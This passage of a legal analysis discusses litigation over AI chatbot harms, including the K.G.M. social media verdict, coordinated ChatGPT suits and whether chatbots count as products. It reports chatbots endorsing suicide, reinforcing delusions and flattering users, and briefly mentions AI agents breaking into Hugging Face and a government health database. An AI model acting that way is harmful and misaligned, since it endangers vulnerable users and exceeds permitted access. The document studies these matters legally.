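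The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has seven questions. The first two ask whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five, on failure to warn, ask whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it, whether it failed to warn them adequately, whether a reasonable company would have warned them, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm. The questions about YouTube are the same. None asks whether either platform was a product or had a defect, because Kuhl had removed those claims in 2023.

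On 25 March the jury answered yes to all fourteen questions, each by ten votes to two, Good Morning America reported. Nine votes are enough in a California civil trial. Jurors put K.G.M.'s losses at $3 million and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. They also found clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud" by both companies, which allowed them to add punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The awards totalled $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google.

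In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She also rejected the First Amendment defence and upheld the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too.

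The companies have a serious argument on appeal. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as design defects, and so gutted Section 230 without a repeal. An endless feed is harder to separate from its content than the Speed Filter was, because people scroll for hours only if there is content to see. An appeals court could fully accept *Lemmon* and still hold, as Gonzalez Rogers did, that Section 230 protects the endless feed.

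The counterargument is that a platform's design can be separated from its content, just as a casino's lack of clocks is separate from its choice of games. K.G.M. had to prove only that the feed's design did harm beyond what the posts would have done anyway, not that an empty feed would be addictive. Appeals courts usually defer to the jury on whether she proved that, because it is largely a question of evidence, but not on whether the law allows the claim at all.

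### Settling the later cases

The appeal could settle for California's trial judges whether the negligence theory is valid. It probably won't decide whether a platform is a product, since the verdict doesn't depend on that.

The companies have meanwhile avoided further verdicts in many of the cases chosen for trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap reached agreements with the next Los Angeles claimant, R.K.C., by July. In October Meta settled with K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, during jury selection, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Three days later Snap settled with her and a 16-year-old claimant, ending that trial before it had properly begun, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. This is close to what Galanter would predict of a repeat player, which would appeal a loss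 that could set a precedent and settle other cases to avoid another loss.

School districts have also sued over the cost of dealing with pupils' problems. Breathitt County in Kentucky, whose case was the first federal one due for trial, settled with all four companies in May. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) criticises the district's agreement with Google for entrenching the company's products in its schools and releasing Google from responsibility for future harm. She warns that hundreds of other districts may be offered the same terms.

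As with tobacco, the largest sums have gone to the states. In March, a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations by Meta, with penalties of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million and to change its platforms, including by restricting its AI chatbots. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 48 states, two weeks into the federal trial of a suit brought by four of them. AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) describes these cases. Like the tobacco settlement, the deal changed how a company operates but did not decide the legal question.

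### What carries over to chatbots

Keller's lawyers could use the method of *Lemmon* almost unchanged. They could point to the missing warning, the lack of any route to a pharmacist, and training that made the chatbot more agreeable over the months. For each, they would say what the company could have done instead.

Plaintiffs should also plead negligence separately, with its own facts. The social media families lost their negligent failure-to-warn claim in 2023 because they had based it on product liability. They tried again without that basis but alleged no facts. In *Defendants' Demurrer to Claims for Sex and Age Discrimination* (2024), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the new version but gave them leave to amend. Two years later, five of the seven questions on each verdict form were about warnings.

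Internal documents matter as much in these cases as they did against the tobacco companies. The families' complaint cited Snap's own 2018 research on Streaks, a feature that counts how many days in a row two friends have exchanged pictures. More than a third of users reportedly said that keeping a Streak going was "extremely" or "very important", and some called the stress "intolerable". An AI company's records of how it tested a model, and of what its staff said about the results, could serve as similar evidence. Once one claimant has obtained such records, others may be able to use them. Lexi Hazam, a lead lawyer for other claimants against the platforms, said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* that the K.G.M. verdict had shown "how credible to juries" the shared evidence was.

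The practice of trying representative cases has also carried over from platform litigation to AI litigation, as have some of the lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., says in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) that it also represents parents of children harmed by AI platforms.

The separation of design from content carries over less well to Keller's case. K.G.M. had to show that Instagram's features harmed her regardless of what she was watching. Keller stopped taking her medicine because of what the chatbot told her, so she can't separate her claim from its words by listing design features. She may not need to, because the company's own model generated the replies, and Section 230 covers only information from someone else. Keller could therefore show a jury the content, which K.G.M. had to leave out. But her claim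 would conflict more directly with the First Amendment, because she would be seeking damages over what the chatbot said.

A 2014 California appeal, *Hardin v. PDX*, falls between the two situations, and its facts are close to Keller's. A woman went blind after taking a drug whose patient leaflet left out the manufacturer's most serious warning. The pharmacy's software had been altered to allow a shorter leaflet. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the software company, because her complaint was that the program cut the text, not that the text itself was harmful. It also let her claim that the program was a defective product proceed, saying only that it could not yet rule the theory out.

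Kuhl thought that *Hardin* might suit product liability because the software did one simple thing and worked the same way for everyone. A general-purpose chatbot fits that description much less well than Instagram does. It writes a different reply for each user, and people use it for recipes, legal letters and medical questions, so her doubts about what an ordinary consumer would expect apply more strongly. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the Florida judge in *Garcia* accepted a product claim over a chatbot app. Keller's lawyers could answer Kuhl with Gonzalez Rogers's method, by asking the court to treat only particular functions, such as a warning screen, as products.

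In 2024 Kuhl dismissed four school districts' negligence claims because their losses were almost all financial and followed from injuries to other people. She wrote in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants' Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024) that if schools could sue, employers could claim for the work that addicted staff had missed. But Gonzalez Rogers let much of the districts' negligence case go ahead in federal court. On Kuhl's view, Keller's employer could not recover the cost of her months off work, but the cyclist she hit would not face that obstacle because the cyclist's injury was physical.

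## Choosing the claimant, the defendant and the court

Families and former users sued OpenAI in 2025 over a 16-year-old's suicide, a 48-year-old's delusions and the killing of an 83-year-old woman by her son. All three cases are now in the same proceeding in San Francisco and concern the same model, GPT-4o. They would still make very different test cases, because each claimant faces different defences and a win for one might do little to help the others.

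### The person harmed

A death is an indisputable injury and usually brings large damages. It can also support claims that a survivor doesn't have. Four of the first families to sue OpenAI allege that the company broke California's criminal law against deliberately encouraging suicide, and they offer the alleged violation as proof of negligence. But the user cannot testify, so jurors may read the conversations without learning why the user believed what the chatbot said.

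A survivor can explain that, but the company will cross-examine her and may question how serious a purely psychological injury was. Keller is well placed here because she survived a stroke. Campaign lawyers file cases over deaths as well as cases for survivors. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. It also announced suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic and who are now recovering.

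Jurors are less likely to blame a child than an adult for trusting a chatbot, but a court might limit its ruling to children. If a judge held that OpenAI must interrupt a 16-year-old's conversations about suicide, that ruling would help Keller, an adult asking about blood clots, very little.

Third parties are the hardest claimants to blame for their own injuries. Suzanne Adams was 83 when her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody can argue that Adams misused ChatGPT or ignored its warnings, but OpenAI can argue that it owed her no duty, as it has in the Florida State University case.

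Claimants have better facts on that point in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. People who were present, including students, filed thirty complaints in a San Francisco federal court in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). According to Edelson, a law firm that represents affected families, about twelve OpenAI employees had identified an imminent risk of serious harm in the shooter's posts months before the shooting. The families allege that managers overruled the employees and that OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. A court could find a duty to warn on those facts without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

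### Arbitration clauses

An arbitration clause in the terms of use can end a test case before a judge considers any of these questions. The clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision is almost impossible to appeal and sets no precedent. Federal law requires courts to enforce most such clauses. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American users included one and gave new users 30 days to opt out. If Keller accepted similar terms and did not opt out, she might never get a ruling from a court.

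The cyclist she hit would not have this problem, and neither does Adams's estate, because a person who never agreed to the terms is usually free to sue.

Children can often avoid contract terms as well. California law lets a minor cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if the minor dies in that period, the heirs can cancel them. But in 2012 a federal judge in Illinois held that children suing Facebook could not reject one of its terms while they kept using the site.

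When an adult dies, the estate can bring a survival claim, which is the claim the dead person would have had, and the family can bring a wrongful death claim for its own loss. The arbitration clause ordinarily still applies to the survival claim. California courts generally treat the wrongful death claim as separate, so parents who never accepted the terms can take it to court, although there is an exception for some agreements with doctors. Texas courts treat the family's claim as derived from the dead person's rights and send it to arbitration too. This difference could matter a great deal to the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23.

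A defendant that relies on another company's terms may also fail to force arbitration. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send claims against Microsoft to arbitration in an unrelated competition case, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. A company may also decide that arbitration isn't worth the bad publicity. In 2024 Disney tried to use the terms of a trial subscription to its streaming service to force arbitration with a widower whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant in one of its resorts, but gave up after a public outcry.

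OpenAI has also used its terms as a defence on the merits. In response to the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old, it argued in part that he had broken its rules on using ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

### The company and the court

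The first American suit over a death linked to a chatbot, filed in October 2024, was against an app maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The cases against OpenAI could have wider effects. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that precedents from the Raine case could affect all AI products because OpenAI markets ChatGPT for general purposes. A precedent that broad would be valuable, but it is also harder to win, given Judge Kuhl's doubts about products with many uses.

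OpenAI makes both the model and the app, so claimants don't have to work out which of the two was at fault. For the same reason, a ruling against OpenAI might not cover a developer whose model is used in another company's app, such as a pharmacy's. In that situation, Keller's lawyers could sue both companies and request internal records from each, and the two defendants might blame each other.

The choice of defendant also affects the choice of court. Federal courts can hear a state-law injury claim if the two sides come from different states. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so Californians suing it generally have to use the state courts. Claimants from other states can choose state or federal court, and if they sue in California's state courts, OpenAI usually cannot move the case to federal court on this ground. The defendant in Keller's case is from another state, so it could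 move the case to federal court unless she also had a genuine claim against a Californian business.

In California, a claimant who wants a precedent on product status has a good reason to prefer state court, since only the state's own appeals courts can settle the question there. The state's jury rules also favour claimants. Ten of the twelve jurors in K.G.M.'s trial found for her, which would not have been enough in federal court, where verdicts must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise.

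### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm, filed seven suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Eight days later they asked California's Judicial Council to assign those seven and the Raines' earlier suit to one judge.

California allows coordination when complex cases in different counties share a significant question of fact or law and one judge can deal with them more fairly and efficiently. This standard is fairly easy to meet. In 1992 an appeals court overturned a refusal to coordinate some 600 suits over breast implants, even though the claimants had different implants from different manufacturers. The first eight ChatGPT suits had much more in common. According to the petition, all concerned GPT-4o and injuries from April 2025 onwards. Five were over deaths, and two of the dead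 were minors.

Four more claimants gave notice of their cases before the hearing, among them First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Adams's estate. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated all twelve cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431. He recommended San Francisco as the site and named the First Appellate District, one of California's six regional appeals courts, to review the rulings. He also stayed the cases until a permanent judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the complaints, which delayed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

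OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, whom Edelson represents, opposed it. Murphy did not record their reasons.

The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They wanted to question each witness only once and to get consistent rulings on new legal questions. They had filed seven of the original eight suits, so they could expect a large say in how the claimants' side was run. They also argued that coordination would make a settlement more likely, which California judges have to consider, but a settlement could end the cases before they set a precedent.

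For OpenAI, one proceeding meant one set of witnesses and one round of legal argument. It also brought delay, because Murphy's order granted a stay before OpenAI's separate request for one was heard. The Raines' suit, which was ten weeks older than the others and concerned a child, could no longer move ahead by itself. In exchange, OpenAI accepted the risk that one bad ruling would damage its position in every case.

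The Raines had the most to lose. They had filed first, with lawyers of their own choosing, and would now have to wait for newer cases and share control with other families' lawyers. Tech Justice Law had helped write their complaint before leaving the case, so the Raines were resisting their own former lawyers. First County Bank had a different reason to worry: its central question, whether OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not the user, could easily be overlooked among cases about users.

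Coordination is probably better for claimants as a group, especially those whose own cases would not cover the cost of 15 experts. It is less clearly better for making law, because separate judges might have disagreed, as Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers did over social media, and conflicting rulings give an appeals court a reason to intervene.

The proceeding has kept growing, and claimants' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the claimants. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members did not cooperate (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

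One of the four is Rachel Lanier, who co-led K.G.M.'s trial team. The Lanier Law Firm's notice, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, puts the number of coordinated suits at 19. Others, such as the Habib, Hill and Works cases, are waiting to join, and Paul Hebert has filed his own complaint as a related action, according to Tech Observer. The product question appears to be still undecided in the coordinated proceeding. A claimant who joins now gets shared evidence and experienced trial lawyers but has little control over which case is tried first.

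### The suit that stayed outside

Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025, less than three weeks after his mother's estate had sued in state court in the same city. Lyons alleges that GPT-4o caused Soelberg's suicide by feeding his delusions over hundreds of hours.

OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss *Lyons v. OpenAI* or pause it until the state courts had finished. It relied on *Colorado River*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that lets a federal court defer to a very similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

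The two estates make the same kinds of claim about the same conversations. But Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg as saying that whether the model encouraged violence towards Adams is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged Soelberg to harm himself. The duty to warn might also differ, since OpenAI could have known about one danger but not the other. Seeborg added that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law by suggesting that he had to defer.

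His ruling lets claimants who qualify for federal court avoid the queue in the state proceeding. It also means two courts could reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4o was defective from the same man's chat history. Seeborg has not decided that question, and if he does so first, Schulman does not have to follow his decision.

Few lawyers would choose the estate of a man who killed his mother as a sympathetic claimant. A win for Lyons would be useful partly because later defendants could not easily attribute it to the jury's sympathy.

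### Who chooses the cases

The groups behind these suits have different aims. Tech Justice Law and the Center for Humane Technology are campaigning organisations. In *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology writes that it helped launch the suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, and that they are meant to set precedents. Tech Justice Law asks for court orders as well as money in several of its cases. In the suit over Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, it wants to establish that AI companies are responsible for the harm their products cause.

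The Social Media Victims Law Center and Edelson are private law firms. Such firms usually take a share of what their clients recover, so they have to pick cases that can pay for themselves, and a good settlement is a success for them whether or not it changes the law. But the Law Center says it aims to use product liability to force companies to design safer products, and Edelson also pursues legislation on chatbots. Edelson (2026) reports that the firm was part of the team that won a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from Anthropic. It can therefore afford a long dispute better than most firms.

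State attorneys general don't need an injured client to sue. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection statute, which lets the office act in the public interest. Eight other states followed on 14 October. Texas sued in state court the same month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on 16 November over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Los Angeles Times reported.

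A state is in a stronger position than Keller in two ways. It never accepted the terms of use, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer. A state also usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's injury. But as Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state could prove that without a court deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

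The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, yet they filed separately in their own courts, the reverse of what happened in California. Counting Florida, courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. If Idaho lost, the ruling would not bind a judge in Kansas, so OpenAI has to win in all nine states or settle.

### Sympathetic cases and larger risks

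A lawyer who wants to win has good reason to choose a case in which a child died and the transcript is shocking. Judges may then stretch the law out of pity for the family and leave a rule that works badly in ordinary cases, or they may tie the ruling so closely to the facts that it helps no other claimant. In the mathematical model of case selection described earlier, the most extreme case moved the boundary least.

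Damages also influence what companies spend on safety. A company that fears verdicts over teenage suicide will invest in age checks and crisis messages, whether or not those address its models' most dangerous failures. A model capable of attacking hospital networks could hurt far more people, but no victim's family can sue until an attack happens.

Defenders of these cases can reply that courts need a real dispute, and that striking facts have produced general rules before. In Donoghue v Stevenson, a case about an alleged snail in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Atkin set out a general principle of duty of care. The families suing OpenAI also allege that it rushed GPT-4o out without proper safety testing, and a duty to test properly would apply to many other dangers. This reply is good if the eventual ruling is about testing, but weak if it is about how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal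 teenager, which is the subject of the strongest evidence in these cases.

Some lawyers have sued directly over AI's larger risks. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026). Its president, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers in a November suit by four non-profit groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups ask a San Francisco state court for an injunction rather than damages. They allege that AI agents have already broken the law without human direction, for instance by getting into an Australian government health database. They also quote the companies' own warnings, including one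 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25 per cent.

That suit does not centre on an injured person, which avoids the problem of sympathy but raises one of standing. Under California's unfair competition law, private claimants must have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The four groups will probably need to show something similar and connect it to what the companies have already done, since a catastrophe that has not happened has caused them no loss. The state's attorney general can sue under the same law without showing any loss.

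## Arguing that an AI system is a product

Any court would recognise Ruth Keller's injury, but to claim strict liability she must also show that a product caused it. The word "product" caused little trouble when lawsuits concerned goods such as lathes and Buicks, and few courts defined it.

The argument usually starts with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a statement of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Judges may adopt it but don't have to. Section 19(a) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible goods. Section 19(b) excludes services, even paid ones.

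Keller used nothing tangible. The model runs on the company's computers, and she saw only its replies on a screen, so her lawyers have to rely on the second half of the definition. They can argue that the company advertised one model and released it to millions of strangers, as a manufacturer does with kettles. The company can answer that it never hands the model over and can alter it overnight. It can add that computing a new reply to each question is closer to what an accountant does.

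*Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985) partly supports Keller's argument. In that case, a California appeals court held that electricity becomes a product once the utility has delivered it to the customer, even though it is intangible and the customer stays connected to the supplier. But electricity is the same in every house and carries no information. Keller was hurt by something she read, and courts have been much less willing to treat written content as a product.

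### Mushrooms and flight charts

Two people bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, relied on it to pick wild mushrooms, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. They thought strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them.

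The readers had relied on a series of rulings against Jeppesen, a company that turned government flight data into charts for pilots. One of its charts showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to use the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. In 1981, after a plane crash, the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product. Every figure on the chart was correct, and the fault was in how it presented them.

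The *Winter* judges did not disturb earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products. They compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A pilot descending through cloud acts on a chart at once, whereas a reader of the guide can stop and think. This difference is not very convincing, since people buy a mushroom guide because they can't tell for themselves which species are deadly. It may matter more that a chart has a single technical use.

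A general-purpose chatbot does both kinds of work. If Keller had typed in her weight and received the wrong dose, she could have called the chatbot a faulty instrument. But she describes months of conversation about whether she needed the medicine at all, which is more like the mushroom guide. The *Winter* judges suggested, without deciding, that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed. It is hard to say what result a general-purpose model was designed for. Her lawyers would look for an answer in the company's documents, such as an instruction that the model must not encourage patients to stop prescribed medicines.

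The choice of court matters here too. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeals court also held that flight charts are products, and the state's trial judges are bound by that decision but not by *Winter*. A case now in San Francisco could require a judge to choose between the two. According to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose are claiming strict liability, alleging that ChatGPT advised him on combining drugs.

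The closest appeals decision about an algorithm went against the claimant. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), June Rodgers sued after her son was killed by a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial a few days earlier. The court had used the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that a charitable foundation developed to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a hearing. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, held that the formula was not a product because nobody had distributed it commercially and because information and recommendations are not tangible property or anything similar to it.

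A company that charges for subscriptions cannot rely on the first reason, but the second could defeat most claims over a chatbot's advice. However, the judges marked their decision as non-precedential, so it does not bind even the trial courts in their own circuit. The formula was also not part of an app that Rodgers could criticise.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, challenged many parts of an app. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her factual allegations.

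Setzer was 14 when he downloaded Character A.I. in April 2023. The app, then rated for children 12 and over, offers conversations with chatbots called Characters. Some had names from fiction, and others had labels such as "therapist". The Characters stuttered and typed "Uhm", showed an ellipsis as though typing, and often insisted they were real people. Setzer spent most of his time with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them and felt he had fallen in love with it. He left his school basketball team and withdrew to his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the Character that he could "come home" to it right now. It urged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

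Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability does not extend to intangible content and ideas. Garcia's lawyers objected to this "all or nothing" approach because an app can have features of both a service and a product.

Judge Anne Conway had no Florida definition of "product" to apply. The state's highest court has adopted the older *Restatement (Second)*, which only gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Florida judges therefore consider the purpose of strict liability and how other courts have ruled. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words, images and ideas as products. For instance, a federal court in Connecticut had dismissed a mother's claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a player to stab her son.

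She placed *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision by a Florida trial court, on the other side. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who said the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product for that claim because the danger came from the app itself and not from any idea in it. She also cited a recommendation in a case against Grindr over the lack of age checks, although the parties ended that case before the district judge decided whether to adopt it. These are fairly weak authorities for a new rule because neither came from an appeals court.

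Conway then divided Garcia's allegations into those about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and those about design, such as the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She held that Character A.I. is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations may have harmed Setzer, she wrote, but they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

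Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product. Chambers describes the ruling as extending to chatbots the method judges had used for social media, which examines each function separately. Conway did hold that the app is a product, but only for some claims and on facts that nobody had yet proved. She was also less exacting than Judge Gonzalez Rogers had been about social media, since she listed the design allegations without asking whether each one resembled something tangible.

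### The maker of the model

Garcia also sued Google, which did not run the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective.

The founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021 on safety grounds, that the founders then left, and that the model behind Character A.I. was first built at Google. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with the specialised computing it needed. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

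Conway said that Google would not be liable if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. But she thought Garcia had alleged more, and let the claim proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component and helped to integrate it. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided which account was right.

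This part of the ruling could matter more for general-purpose models than the part about the app. Many companies build their products on a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If a pharmacy's app had misled Keller, she could use *Garcia* to argue that the model inside it was a defective component. She would need evidence that the model was defective or that its developer had helped to build it into the app. Just making a model available to the public would probably not be enough to make the developer liable.

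The component Conway described was the model, which was allegedly defective because it seemed human. Since a model can seem human only through what it writes, her distinction between the app and the expressions within it is less clear than it first appears.

### Testing the line on three defects

The missing age check is the easiest allegation to treat as a claim about design. Character Technologies could have checked users' ages before they talked to a Character, without changing any adult's conversations. According to a post republished in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, *Garcia* allows product claims of this sort, along with claims about controls on indecent content, but not claims about the conversations themselves. Such a ruling would greatly help the families of children but not Keller, who is an adult and would have passed the check.

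Persistent memory, which saves details from earlier conversations for use in later ones, is harder to classify. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The company can limit the memory, switch it off or erase it after a month, whatever details it holds. In that respect, it resembles an ordinary machine part. But memory can hurt a user through conversation only by affecting the chatbot's replies. Keller would have to show that six months of stored complaints about side effects made the seventh month's replies more reassuring, and her main evidence would be the replies.

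Conway's reasoning should allow that claim. If the harmful conversations were possible only because of the memory, the defect is in the design and caused harm through the words. But this reasoning is hard to limit. Every sentence a chatbot produces is possible only because of how someone designed it, so any complaint about content could become one about design. The mushroom guide's errors were possible only because the publisher had printed the book, and no court would accept that as a reason not to apply *Winter*.

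The last alleged defect is a single harmful sentence, such as the Character's final reply to Setzer or a message telling Keller that she would be fine. Under Conway's wording, such a sentence is an expression within the app, so it cannot be the defect, though it can be evidence of one. A lawyer who wants to rely on *Garcia* should therefore say what was wrong with the system before it produced the sentence, and what the company could have changed without listing forbidden sentences.

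Keller could do this by pointing to a missing warning. The company could have shown everyone who asked about stopping a prescribed drug the same message, telling them to speak to a pharmacist first. This fix is about as narrow as those in the drivers' and pilots' cases, and the chatbot could still discuss side effects. But her stronger grievance is that the chatbot kept agreeing with her.

### Is agreeableness a design?

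Claimants in the coordinated ChatGPT cases similarly allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm by, among other things, reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death also alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

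The tendency to agree with users can come from training. After a model learns from a large body of text, developers adjust it using judgments about which of its replies are better. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their preferences can make agreement more likely on every subject. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company replaced one version of the model with another rather than removing particular statements, much as a carmaker might replace a faulty part.

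This is good evidence that agreeableness is a property of the system. An agreeable model has no message of its own, since one user will get the answer that a diet works and another that the same diet is useless. Keller's experts could test for agreeableness by asking the model the same question about her medicine many times, changing only whether the user seems to want to stop taking it. If the medical answer changed with the user's wishes, she could describe the defect without objecting to any particular opinion. If every user got the same reassurance, the fault would be bad information, and her claim would have the same problem as the one over the mushroom guide.

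The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, gives the opposing view in *Garcia*. It argues that developers code, train and fine-tune models through "indisputably expressive decisions" to get the outputs they want. On this view, a model's manner is like a magazine's house style. An editor may choose to flatter readers, and no court would call that a design defect.

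The company could also argue almost the reverse of FIRE's objection, that nobody wrote or programmed any particular reply, so there is no design decision behind it for a jury to judge. It would have trouble arguing both, because the more carefully its staff chose a tendency, the easier it is to call it their design, and if nobody chose it, it is harder to call it their expression. But deliberate choices can also be expressive, as the magazine shows, so proving that the company intended the tendency would not be enough to make it a product defect.

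The Las Vegas chart may be the best precedent for Keller on this point. Jeppesen was liable because the chart presented correct information in a way that misled people who relied on it for a technical task. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot whose account of a drug changes with the patient's hopes, but would be less likely to apply it to one that praises a user's poetry. Conway's treatment of human mannerisms as design also helps Keller, although she did not explain why "Uhm" counts as design and a declaration of love does not.

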